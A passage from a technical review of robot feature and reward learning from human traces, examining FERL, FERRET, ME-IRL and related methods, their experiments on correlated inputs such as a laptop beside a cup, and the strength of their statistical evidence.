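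They also proved that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to large changes in the reward. The reason is easiest to see with weak preferences. If a person can go over the laptop, with a laptop total of 2, or around it at no penalty, a laptop weight of 0.01 makes them choose the path around it 50.5% of the time under the Boltzmann model. A weight of −0.01, which means that they like hovering over the laptop, gives 49.5%. Telling either rate reliably from an even split would take about 40,000 demonstrations. Even then, a slight tendency to choose the shorter path for some unrelated reason could reverse the inferred preference.

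Few people would notice an error in a preference that weak, but the example shows that precision and correctness depend on different things. Feature traces also involve assumptions. If a person starts every trace 10 centimetres to the side of the laptop to avoid bumping into the screen, FERL will by default treat those starting points as the worst states, and more traces with the same habit will reinforce the error.

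### An experiment with separate sets of traces

Testing the original hypothesis properly would require sets of traces that don't overlap. For instance, 12 people could each give 40 traces for each of three features: table, laptop and proxemics. Each person's traces for one feature would divide into 20 sets of two, ten sets of four, four sets of ten or two sets of 20. The researchers would train ten networks on each set, from the same ten random starting points, and keep the number of updates and the balance between pairs and ties the same for every set size.

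They could then compare the networks' values on the same test states:

| Networks to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Same traces, different starting parameters | Randomness in training |
| Different traces from one person, same starting parameters | Sensitivity to the choice of traces, plus any remaining randomness in training |
| Traces from different people, same starting parameters | The same, plus differences between people's habits |
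| One person's networks, averaged, against the true feature | Mistakes that the person makes consistently, plus any built into the method |

If the hypothesis is right, the differences within one person's traces should shrink as the sets grow from two traces to 20, while the differences between people might shrink much less. The design requires 12,960 networks, but each has only about 6,000 parameters, so most of the work would be collecting the 1,440 traces. Adding non-overlapping sets of demonstrations from the same people, with the same mix of situations in each set, would give a fairer comparison with ME-IRL.

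Existing data could answer part of the question. Researchers could randomly divide a pool of 20 expert traces into ten sets of two, four sets of five or two sets of ten, and repeat this many times. If the expert gave the traces independently, two sets with no traces in common should differ as much, on average, as two newly collected sets, whether the traces are used to train a neural network or to compute an average. Researchers could also split each user study participant's ten traces into two sets of five in the same way, to see whether sets from different people differ more than sets from the same person.

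## What extra traces cannot fix: correlated inputs and ambiguous scenes

Extra traces average out random errors, but they correct a misleading pattern only if some of them do not follow it. In the FERL experiments, many of these patterns came from the robot's body. When the hand moves, the wrist and elbow usually move too, so a network can learn to predict the feature from the wrong joint. Objects that always stand together are a harder problem, because moving the arm cannot separate them.

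### From 97 inputs to nine

Thirteen numbers fully describe the scene in the FERL experiments: the robot's seven joint angles and three coordinates for each of two objects. The angles determine every joint's position and orientation, but Bobu and colleagues got much better features from the same traces when they calculated them beforehand, so that the network didn't have to learn the arm's geometry. The full input then had 97 numbers: 7 angles, 21 joint coordinates, 6 object coordinates and 63 orientation values.

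Much of this information overlaps, and the networks often relied on spurious correlations. A simplified version of the table feature shows how this happens. Suppose the feature is the height of the hand, and in every trace each of the other joints falls half as far as the hand. A linear model with a weight of 1 on the hand fits these traces perfectly, but so does any other set of weights with

$$w_{\text{hand}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j = 1.$$

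FERL uses weight decay, which favours the solution with the smallest squared weights. That solution spreads the weight over all the joints. The last column of the table shows the error in a state where the other joints are 0.2 higher than in the traces for the same hand height.

| Other joints in the input | Weight on the hand | Weight on each other joint | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0 |
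| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Adding a hundred more traces with the same posture would not change these numbers, but a few with the elbow raised would correct them, because only a weight of 1 on the hand fits both postures. Few people, though, would think to vary the elbow while teaching the robot about height.

Bobu and colleagues therefore reduced the input instead of asking for more traces. They first cut it to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and nine for the hand's orientation. This was still too many for two of the six features, proxemics and "test laptop location", which were significantly worse than when the network received only positions. The other four features had no serious problems. Even so, training on positions or orientation alone gave lower errors for every feature and every number of traces, so the main experiments did this.

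Bobu and colleagues also tried an automatic rule for choosing between the two sets of inputs, so that a person doesn't have to. For each set, the rule trains a network on half of the traces for 10 passes and calculates its loss on the other half. It then keeps the set with the lower loss and trains a new network on all the traces. The rule picked the right set in about 85% of experiments and fixed the problem with proxemics and "test laptop location", but the results varied more between runs.

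Choosing the wrong inputs can greatly increase the error. Suppose the normalised error is 0.1 with the right inputs and 0.8 with the wrong ones. If the choice is right 85% of the time, the average error is about 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.25, even if nothing else varies. Someone who teaches three features would have only a 61% chance of getting the right inputs for all of them, if the choices are independent. Neither set of inputs is enough for a feature that depends on both position and orientation, such as tilting the cup near the laptop.

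Even when trained on just 27 position coordinates, the network missed the finer structure of the "between objects" feature. When Bobu and colleagues trained it on only nine of them, those of the hand and the two objects, it recovered that structure. The traces therefore contained enough information, and the 18 coordinates of the other joints had interfered with learning. But the researchers could select those nine only because they already knew the true feature.

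### Accurate predictions from the wrong inputs

The automatic rule tests each network on traces from the same person and the same scene. If the elbow follows the hand in all of them, a network that relies on the elbow will pass. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that such a test can be misleading. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot trajectories, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

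| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a short distance. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference continues to decrease past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A laptop feature has the same flaw if every trace moves away from the laptop to the right.

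Irrelevant inputs worsened performance on the reaching task, almost in proportion to their number. In the feeding task, removing them didn't help, because the misleading input was the position difference, which the true reward also uses. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that showed whether the robot had successfully scratched. They cite FERL as a possible way to learn such high-level features.

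These rewards were learned from comparisons of whole trajectories. Feature traces offer some protection because the person deliberately starts them in bad states, which the robots in this study reached only by exploiting errors in the reward. Traces do not protect against a pattern that holds in every state the person can show.

### A laptop and a cup that never separate

Suppose a cup always stands 20 centimetres to the right of the laptop. Let $x$ be the horizontal position of the robot's hand, $\ell$ that of the laptop and $c$ that of the cup, with $c = \ell + \delta$ in every trace. Any feature $f$ that depends on the hand's position relative to the laptop then has a twin that depends on its position relative to the cup:

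$$g(x - c) = f(x - c + \delta) = f(x - \ell).$$

Let $f$ be closeness to the laptop and $g$ be closeness to a point 20 centimetres to the left of the cup. The two functions have the same value in every recorded state, so they have the same loss on every ordered pair and every tie. Ten thousand such traces would provide no more evidence for one over the other than a single trace does.

Robot traces can rule out some simpler mistakes. If the hand moves from the laptop over the cup and beyond, closeness to the cup itself rises before it falls, which contradicts the ordering. But a network that receives raw coordinates can represent the shifted version of that feature just as easily. If neither object ever moves, the network could also learn closeness to a fixed spot on the table.

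Now suppose the person keeps the hand still and slides the laptop 40 centimetres to the left, leaving the cup where it was. Closeness to the laptop falls from its highest value to zero, while closeness to the point beside the cup or to the fixed spot stays the same. If the person records this as a trace, the loss on the pair of its first and last states is 0.31 under the laptop feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and 0.69 under the other two. This one trace provides evidence for the laptop feature that no number of robot traces from the original scene could provide.

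Amin and Singh (2016) draw the same distinction for rewards in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separating ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that comes from observing too few environments. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes the best behaviour, so observing behaviour can't reveal the constant or the multiplier. This ambiguity is harmless, and they remove it by scaling every reward to run from 0 to 1, much as FERL scales its features. The remaining ambiguity disappears after a few well-chosen environments, if the learner can design them freely and the demonstrator always acts optimally. According to Cao and colleagues, two environments are typically enough if they differ in the right way; moving the laptop and cup together, for example, would not help to tell them apart.

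Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze with three goal squares. An expert who always walks to the nearest goal never reveals the other two, however many times the learner watches. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible rewards and picks the maze in which its best compromise between them would do worst. After demonstrations in three such mazes, it located all three goals and most of the lava squares that the expert avoided. They note that relocating objects or adding obstacles often takes little effort.

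Variety within each scene matters as well as the number of scenes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found that robots trained to imitate large collections of demonstrations learn shortcuts when each dataset has little variety and differs greatly from the others. For instance, if the laptop always stands beside a cup in one home and beside a lamp in another, a network could rely on the cup in the first and the lamp in the second.

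### Learning from edits to the scene

FERRET, a method from Ngui and colleagues, lets people teach features by moving objects as well as the robot. In a scene edit, the robot replays the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. The robot's speed, posture and path stay the same, so they can't explain why the movement became acceptable. But scene edits can't teach preferences about the robot's own motion, so Ngui and colleagues see the two kinds of trace as complementary.

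They compared two designs for the feature network. The relational model describes the scene from the hand's point of view. For each object $o$, it calculates a list of numbers $r_o$ that includes:

- the hand's position relative to the object
- the distance to the object's centre and to the edge of its footprint
- the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot
- the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying.

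The same small network $g$ scores each object separately, and the model combines the scores:

$$\phi(s) = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_{o} e^{g(r_o)/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

The expression inside the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores −1, its value is 2.00, so the cup has almost no effect. If both score 2, its value is 2.35. The model can therefore handle any number of objects, although many objects with moderately high scores raise the total. The model uses relative positions, and moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left changes these in the same way as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right.

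The graph model has to learn most of these relations itself. It represents the scene as a network of points, with one for the hand, one for each object's centre and eight for each object's corners. A scene with a laptop and a cup has 19 points. Connections run from corners to their object's centre, between the centres of objects, and from every point to the hand. Each connection carries the relative position of its two ends. In each round, every point combines information from the points connected to it, and the hand's final state determines the feature value.

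One version, Graph, runs two rounds. Information about the cup can reach the laptop in the first round and the hand in the second, so the model can represent an open cup next to a laptop. The other version, SoftGraph, runs one round and limits the influence of distant objects by scaling each relative position $p$ to $p/(k + \lVert p \rVert)$. If $k$ were 30 centimetres, the scaled position would have length 0.25 for an object 10 centimetres away and 0.91 for one three metres away, so a 30-fold difference in distance would shrink to less than fourfold. This makes the model less likely to use a large object, such as the table, as a stand-in for absolute position.

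### Three tests of FERRET

Ngui and colleagues compared these models with FERL in three simulated scenarios. They created the traces themselves and trained each model with five random seeds for each number of traces. In the first scenario, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop. In the second, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid sat beside the laptop, and the researchers moved the laptop to a new place for the test. In the third, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

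| Test | FERL | Relational model | Graph and SoftGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, robot traces | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned the feature, though Graph needed more traces |
| Laptop, scene edits | High values only in small areas over the laptop | Learned the feature | Zone too wide |
| Laptop beside cup, robot traces | Zone stayed at the original location | Zone stayed at the original location | Zone stayed at the original location |
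| Laptop beside cup, scene edits | Did not link the feature to the laptop | Close to the true feature | Zone too wide |
| Open or closed cup, robot traces | Same feature for both | More error than the graph models with a closed cup | Almost no error with a closed cup |

With robot traces, every model failed in the ambiguous scene. The relational model's inputs identified which object was the laptop and which was the cup, but that was not enough while the two stayed together.

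Scene edits solved the problem only for the relational model. Ngui and colleagues attribute FERL's failure to its input, which they say contains too little information about the scene. But FERL does receive the objects' coordinates, so it may also fail partly because it has to learn how to compare them with the hand's position. The relational model receives that comparison as input.

The graph models may have done worse because a scene edit is ambiguous. Sliding the laptop away from the cup increases the distance between hand and laptop, but also the distance between laptop and cup. The edit could in principle mean that the two objects shouldn't stand together. The graph models can represent that preference, but the relational model can't because it only considers the hand and one object at a time. Ngui and colleagues' more general explanation is that a model can be less robust when it is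 able to mix any object's geometry into a feature. Their graph models also learned too wide a zone in the scene without a cup, so the cup can't be the only cause.

The third test favoured the graph models. Ngui and colleagues combined robot traces for an open cup with an equal number of "no preference" traces for a closed one. Without the closed-cup traces, the cup would have been open in all the data, which would then have contained no evidence that being open mattered. FERL was bound to fail because its input doesn't include whether the cup is open. Adding that input to FERL would have made the comparison more informative.

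Robot traces from several arrangements of the objects would have been another useful baseline. In the FERL experiments, the expert taught "test laptop location" by moving the laptop between traces, which would also distinguish the laptop from a stationary cup. The advantage of scene edits may therefore come from the variety they provide rather than from holding the robot's movement fixed. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study to see how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. Some things that matter to people, such as a built-in stove, can be moved in extended reality but not in a real kitchen.

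### What each remedy rules out

Hand-built relations, questions to the person and changes to the scene each correct different mistakes. The table shows what each does for a robot that learned about a laptop while a cup stood beside it and neither object moved.

| Change to the teaching | Could the robot still learn a point beside the cup? | Could it still learn a fixed spot on the table? |
|---|---|---|
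| More robot traces in the same scene | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs give only positions relative to objects | Yes | No |
| The person says that the cup is irrelevant, and the robot drops its coordinates | No | Yes |
| Both of the above | No | No |
| The person moves the laptop but not the cup | No | No |
| The person moves both together | Yes | No |

Hand-built relations bring back some of the engineering that FERL was supposed to avoid. The engineer doesn't have to think of laptops, but must still decide that preferences depend on distances from the hand to single objects. That covers many preferences about a robot arm, but not keeping an open cup away from a laptop while the robot is carrying something else.

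### Causal learning also needs varied scenes

Both FERL papers suggest causal learning as a better way to handle correlated inputs, and in particular a method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It divides the data into environments and looks for a representation on which the same predictor works best in all of them. For features, each environment could be a different arrangement of the table. A practical version of the method minimises

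$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ L_e(\Phi, w) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_w L_e(\Phi, w) \big\rVert^2 \Big],$$

where $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the network that computes the representation, and $w$ is the set of weights applied to its output. The second term is zero only if no small change to $w$ would improve the predictions in any single environment. If the cup stands to the right of the laptop in one scene and to the left in another, a point 20 centimetres to the left of the cup predicts the feature well in the first scene and badly in the second. No single weight on it is best in both, so training penalises it. If the cup is always on the right, the penalty can't detect the problem.

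The method may need many scenes. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a linear classification problem with unlimited data from each environment. They proved that the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than misleading dimensions, and otherwise relies on misleading inputs. The laptop feature depends on four of FERL's 27 positions. If the other 23 were all misleading, the person would have to arrange the scene in at least 24 ways. This is only a rough comparison, because a feature network isn't linear and the joint positions aren't independent. In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the method can fail badly unless the test environments resemble the training ones.

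Ovinnikov and colleagues had better results with a related penalty for demonstrations, although they varied the physics in their tests, not the arrangement of objects. Their theory also requires data from several sources that differ in the demonstrators' preferences, the starting states or the way the environment responds to actions. A person who has to rearrange the table anyway could move the laptop and record scene edits, which target the one object that matters.

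### Asking which inputs matter

A person can often identify the irrelevant inputs. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking them whether position or orientation matters for a feature. This one question would replace a rule that is wrong 15% of the time. Masked IRL gets similar information from written instructions.

*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* tested such questions on nine concepts, including "near", "above" and "upright". The robot asked whether the concept involved only one object, whether absolute or relative positions mattered, and whether the objects' sizes mattered. It then removed inputs according to the answers. The questions made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts. However, the answers came from a simulated person who was always right. Someone who wrongly said that size was irrelevant would have made the robot remove information it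 needed.

People can also explain their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a robot that sees people choose a large red box over a small blue one every time. Size and colour are perfectly correlated, so the robot can't tell which one matters. Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction $\psi$, and the method splits the representation of each trajectory into a part along that direction and a remainder:

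$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_\parallel(\tau).$$

Training makes the first part explain the choice. One version also makes the two trajectories' rewards from the remainder equal, while another only encourages the first part to differ more than the remainder. In tests that changed the correlations, for example by swapping the colours of the boxes, ReCouPLe's rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines'.

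A reason names the property that matters, but the network still has to learn to recognize that property. If every large box in the data is red, the network could learn to detect red instead of size, so it needs other examples in which size and colour don't go together. FERL avoids this difficulty because its inputs are labelled coordinates, so the robot can drop the right numbers when someone says that the cup is irrelevant.

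### Learning from cameras and depth sensors

A robot that learns directly from images or point clouds can't ask a person which of its thousands of inputs matter, because a single pixel or point has no fixed meaning. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* avoids this problem in two stages. The person first teaches the concept in a simulator, where the inputs are meaningful. The learned concept is then used to label 80,000 simulated scenes for training a second network that uses point clouds.

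The simulator can also place objects independently of each other. This breaks accidental pairings like the laptop and cup, but it helps only if the first network hasn't already learned to track the cup.

The alternative, training a point-cloud network directly on the person's answers, did reasonably well for "near" and two versions of "above", which depend on the positions of the objects. It was no better than chance for the other six concepts, which also depend on an object's shape or which way it faces. In most cases, the two-stage method classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly after 500 yes-or-no labels, which an experienced user could give in about ten minutes. The labels in the experiment were simulated, and the method tolerated errors in 1–10% of them.

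The researchers also used the learned concepts to choose new positions for objects, as a robot would. For most concepts, more than half of the chosen positions satisfied the true concept, compared with only about 10% for some of the directly trained networks. Success rates were often lower than classification accuracy, probably because a search for the best position tends to find positions that the network misclassifies.

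## Whether taught features give better rewards than demonstrations alone

Even a flawed feature can be worth teaching if it leads to a better reward. Bobu and colleagues tested whether taught features improve rewards by comparing FERL with ME-IRL, which learns a neural network reward from demonstrations and must learn any features it needs within that network. FERL's rewards were usually more accurate, but the size of the improvement depended on the measure, how many features the robot had to learn, and who taught them.

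### One missing feature

In the online experiments, an expert taught the real JACO arm. The arm already had two exact features and had to learn a third.

| Task | Known features | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop missing | Cup tilt, height above the table | Closeness to the laptop |
| Table missing | Cup tilt, closeness to the laptop | Height above the table |
| Proxemics missing | Cup tilt, height above the table | Closeness to a person |

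The true weights were 0 for cup tilt and 10 for both the other known feature and the missing one. The zero weight tests whether a method can ignore an irrelevant feature. Suppose height and closeness to the laptop both run from 0 to 1. A hand at a height of 0.4 with a closeness of 0.5 then has a penalty of 4 + 5 = 9, however the cup is tilted. A learner that located the laptop but gave closeness a weight of 2 instead of 10 would accept five times as much added closeness as the person would for the same reduction in height.

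FERL learned the missing feature from traces and its weight from pushes, while ME-IRL learned both from demonstrations of the whole task. To keep the comparison fair, Bobu and colleagues also gave ME-IRL the known features. ME-IRL's network has two layers of 128 units that reduce the 27 positions to a single number, and a final layer that combines this number with the known features. So ME-IRL also had only one feature to learn.

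The expert varied the start and goal positions of the demonstrations. When the laptop feature was the missing one, some demonstrations began high up and far from the laptop, so that only height mattered, and others began directly above it.

Each method received the same number of traces or demonstrations, up to ten. Demonstrations averaged 61 states. The 2022 paper gives an average of 31 states per trace, but Bobu and colleagues gave 39 in the 2021 version, which reports identical test statistics for the same experiments. Ten traces therefore contained about 310 or 390 states, and ten demonstrations about 610, so ME-IRL had more states to learn from in either case. The number of states is a poor measure of information, though, since the robot also learns something about each state in a trace from the order of the states.

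### Three ways to score a reward

The first measure, reward accuracy, compares the learned reward with the true one in the 10,000 test states. Doubling a reward doesn't change which path is best, so the researchers rescaled both rewards to run from 0 to 1 before taking the mean squared error.

This rescaling makes the measure sensitive to extreme values. Suppose a learned reward is perfect except in one state, where the penalty is twice the true maximum. Rescaling then halves every other penalty. If the true penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is about 0.08, the same as guessing 0.5 everywhere. The robot would still choose almost exactly the right paths. This could happen with either method.

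Behaviour accuracy is closer to what a user would notice. For 100 random pairs of start and goal, the robot plans a path under the learned reward. The researchers score this path with the true reward, then divide that score by the score of the path planned under the true reward. If the robot's path has a true penalty of 50 and the ideal path has a penalty of 40, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and higher values are worse.

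The 2022 paper adds a third measure, test probability, which runs in the opposite direction. The researchers plan 100 paths under the true reward and calculate how likely each would be if the learned reward were correct:

$$P(\tau^* \mid \hat R) \propto \frac{e^{\hat\beta \hat R(\tau^*)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{100} e^{\hat\beta \hat R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the path planned under the true reward, $\hat R$ is the learned reward, and the $\tau_j$ are 100 alternatives with the same start and goal. The researchers fit $\hat\beta$ separately for each learned reward. This limits how badly a reward can do, because if it tends to rank the good paths below the alternatives, the best fit is $\hat\beta = 0$, which makes all paths equally likely.

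The alternative paths come from planning under random weighted sums of features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no theoretical justification, but say it produces diverse paths in practice. The method may slightly favor FERL, because the alternatives differ mainly in properties that features describe.

### A large gain in accuracy and a smaller one in behaviour

FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than ME-IRL's at every amount of data ($F(1, 595) = 335.53$, $p < .0001$). FERL's error fell steadily as the expert added traces. ME-IRL's error showed no such trend and varied more with the choice of demonstrations. Coloured maps of the test states showed that ME-IRL had learned roughly where the laptop or the person was but had not balanced the features well.

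FERL's paths were also better under the true reward ($F(1, 596) = 14.98$, $p = .0001$), but this effect was much smaller. By the usual conversion from $F$, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the remaining variation in reward accuracy but only 2.5% in behaviour accuracy. One likely reason is that many random routes never come near the laptop or the person, so even a poor reward leads to an acceptable path. The average could then hide a large difference on the few routes where a mistake matters.

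The two tests also support different conclusions. The 595 degrees of freedom are consistent with 600 trained rewards, from three tasks, two methods, ten amounts of data and ten runs of each combination. These runs drew on shared pools of traces and demonstrations, so the $F$ value overstates the independent evidence. This overlap is unlikely to explain the result, because the effect is so large and FERL is ahead throughout.

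The figure of 596 is consistent with 600 paths instead, 100 for each combination of method and task. The researchers seem to have trained one reward per combination and tested it on many paths. Their $p$ value is therefore evidence that the result would hold for new paths, but not that it would hold for a new set of ten demonstrations. This gap matters because ME-IRL's results varied so much.

For test probability, Bobu and colleagues report a chart but no significance test. FERL gave the good paths a higher probability than ME-IRL did.

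### Learning every feature from scratch

The 2022 paper added the offline experiments, in which the robot starts with no features. The true reward depended on height above the table in the first task. The second task added closeness to the laptop, and the third also added closeness to a person. Features in the same reward had equal weights. ME-IRL now had only the 27 positions as input.

FERL needed both traces and demonstrations this time, with the demonstrations used to set the weights. The table shows the most data each method received, based on averages of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.

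| Features in the reward | FERL's data | States for FERL | ME-IRL's data | States for ME-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 374 | 10 demonstrations | 640 |
| Two | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 748 | 20 demonstrations | 1,280 |
| Three | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,122 | 30 demonstrations | 1,920 |

ME-IRL had 71% more states than FERL in each task. FERL required slightly more movements from the person (33 instead of 30 in the last task), although most of them were shorter. The researchers left out the smallest comparison, one trace per feature against one demonstration per feature, because FERL would have had more data in it.

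FERL's rewards were again more accurate overall ($F(1, 535) = 148.84$, $p < .0001$), a difference that accounts for about 22% of the remaining variation. But with enough demonstrations, ME-IRL also learned a good reward for the single-feature task. This isn't surprising, because the height of the hand is one of the network's 27 inputs and the network only has to pass it through.

The two methods were closer on behaviour. ME-IRL's paths were as good as FERL's in the single-feature task, and across all three tasks the methods did not differ significantly. Bobu and colleagues suspected that this easy task was hiding an effect, so they repeated the test on the other two and found that FERL was better ($F(1, 397) = 5.75$). They report $p = .0097$, but this $F$ corresponds to about .017, which is still below the usual threshold of .05. The choice of method accounts for only about 1.4% of the remaining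 variation.

Their explanation is plausible, since demonstrations should become more ambiguous as a reward combines more features. But they dropped the easy task after seeing that the test on all the data had failed, which makes a significant result easier to obtain. It would have been more direct to use all the data to test whether FERL's advantage grows from one task to the next. Test probability was likewise similar between methods for one feature and higher under FERL for two and three.

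To check whether they had chosen a weak version of ME-IRL, Bobu and colleagues also tried a simpler one that learns a weighted sum of up to ten random features, each computed by an untrained network. It did consistently worse than the deep network. Adding random features helped in the single-feature task but not in the others, so a learner can't easily make up for missing features with arbitrary ones.

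All these rewards use the same three features. None includes the two hardest features from the earlier tests, the relocated laptop and the space between two objects. The reward comparison therefore does not directly test what happens when someone moves the laptop.

### Twelve novices with a mouse

An expert who knows the algorithm can choose traces that suit it, so Bobu and colleagues also ran the user study, in which 12 people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to drag a simulated arm because the pandemic had ruled out using the real one. The participants came from the university campus and were between 18 and 30, and 11 of them were men. Practice took about ten minutes, and all 12 declined the offer of a second attempt.

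With ten traces per feature, both the participants and the researchers, who served as experts, taught features that were far better than untrained networks ($F(2, 103) = 132.75$, $p < .0001$ across the three groups). The participants' features had higher errors than the experts', but not significantly so ($p = .0964$).

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that novices teach as well as experts. The reported $p$ value implies a gap of about 2.1 standard errors, which would give a $p$ value of about .04 if these were the only two groups. The reported value is higher because Tukey's test allows for comparisons between three pairs of groups. The matching 95% interval runs from a slight advantage for the participants to an advantage for the experts more than twice as large as the one observed. The researchers don't claim that the groups were equal. To show practical equality, they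 would have had to decide how large a difference matters and find that the whole interval lay below it.

The participants also rated the experience on seven-point scales, answering eight questions before they saw their features and eleven afterwards. Overall, they found it easy to think of traces, felt they understood how traces shaped the feature, and believed they had taught it successfully. They were less clearly positive about the effort, time and stress involved. Several blamed the mouse, and one wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult". Bobu and colleagues caution that people in a study may lean towards positive answers.

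The better teachers were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, and the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly strong ($p = .001$). They were also more likely to think they had succeeded and to find the teaching easy ($p$ about .02 for both). Since the researchers tested at least eight questions, only the result about certainty would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

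### When novices' features become rewards

Bobu and colleagues then used the participants' features to learn rewards. With one feature missing, FERL's rewards were still more accurate than ME-IRL's ($F(1, 62) = 41.25$, $p < .0001$), even though ME-IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The choice of method accounted for about 40% of the variation not explained by other factors. When every feature came from a novice, FERL no longer had a significant advantage.

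The researchers attribute this to combining several noisy features. A rough calculation suggests this explanation is incomplete. The calculation assumes that each learned feature ranges from 0 to 1 with a typical error of 0.1, that the weights are equal and correct, and that the total penalty is divided by the number of features so it also ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives the typical error in the reward.

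| Features in the reward | Errors are independent | Errors all point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One exact, one learned | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One learned | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two learned | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Three learned | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The exact feature halves the error in the online tasks. Three noisy features do only slightly worse on this measure than one noisy feature paired with an exact one if their errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel. They do considerably worse if the errors are correlated, as when someone who always stops the hand too soon makes the zones around both the laptop and the person too small.

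The weights are another possible source of error. FERL had to learn all of them offline from at most three demonstrations, and a flawed feature can distort the other features' weights as well as its own.

The single-feature task may also have contributed. On that task, FERL doesn't benefit from an exact feature or from errors that cancel, and it is the task on which ME-IRL does best. The researchers tested all three tasks together and don't report repeating the test without the easy task, as they did in the expert comparison of behaviour. The combined test could have missed an advantage of novice-taught features for more complex rewards.

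Neither test shows how well a novice could teach a whole reward, because an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights online and the demonstrations that set them offline. ME-IRL's demonstrations also came from an expert. Novices' demonstrations would probably have been worse, so FERL might have kept its advantage if both methods had relied on novices. Bobu and colleagues suggest this and are optimistic about traces given on a real arm.

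Part of the difficulty may have been judging three-dimensional distances on a flat screen. A different group, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), offers some evidence on this in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, which repeated the FERL feature experiments with a different robot arm, a UR5e. They recorded 20 traces per feature by moving a virtual arm while wearing a headset, and 20 more by guiding the physical arm. For each feature and recording method, they trained ten networks on random sets of ten traces.

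The two kinds of trace gave similar errors for the table and proxemics features. The virtual traces gave lower errors for the laptop feature, probably because the headset displayed a translucent column above the laptop that showed where to start, and it is hard to judge by eye whether a hand held high up is directly over a laptop. The problem in the FERL study may therefore have been the mouse and screen rather than simulation itself. But the researchers gave all the traces themselves, so novices might not do as well with a headset. The researchers also didn't go on to learn or compare any rewards.

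### Was the comparison fair?

ME-IRL had several advantages. It received more states in every comparison, and it had access to the known features in the online tasks. Its demonstrations came from an expert who tried to make them informative. In the novice tests, it still used that expert's data from the real arm, while beginners taught FERL's features using a mouse. These advantages make FERL's win with one missing feature more convincing and its failure to win offline harder to interpret.

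FERL, on the other hand, was given the relevant features, since the teachers provided traces for exactly those features of the true reward that weren't already known. Someone at home might teach an irrelevant feature or forget an important one. If the person never taught closeness to people, offline FERL couldn't represent it, even if the demonstrations clearly avoided people. ME-IRL could at least learn something about it from the same demonstrations.

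The expert who recorded ME-IRL's demonstrations also knew the features and focused some demonstrations on each one. But ME-IRL received all the demonstrations as a single unlabeled set, whereas FERL received a separate set of traces for each feature. A stronger baseline could have used labels such as "this demonstration is about the laptop".

Masked IRL, from Hwang and colleagues, suggests that such information can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Without hints about which inputs to ignore, a learner needed 4.7 times as many on average to do equally well. We can't infer from this how much ME-IRL would gain on FERL's tasks, where the learner, the inputs and the rewards were different. But the result suggests that part of FERL's advantage could come from knowing what the input is about, and that demonstrations might provide some of the same benefit if they came with a hint.

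People can also use hints. Merker and colleagues asked 12 participants to guide a real robot arm through extra demonstrations after the robot had learned from a set that neglected one feature. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first acted out what it had learned, and in a third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured the change in reward as a fraction of the full range of possible scores.

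| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

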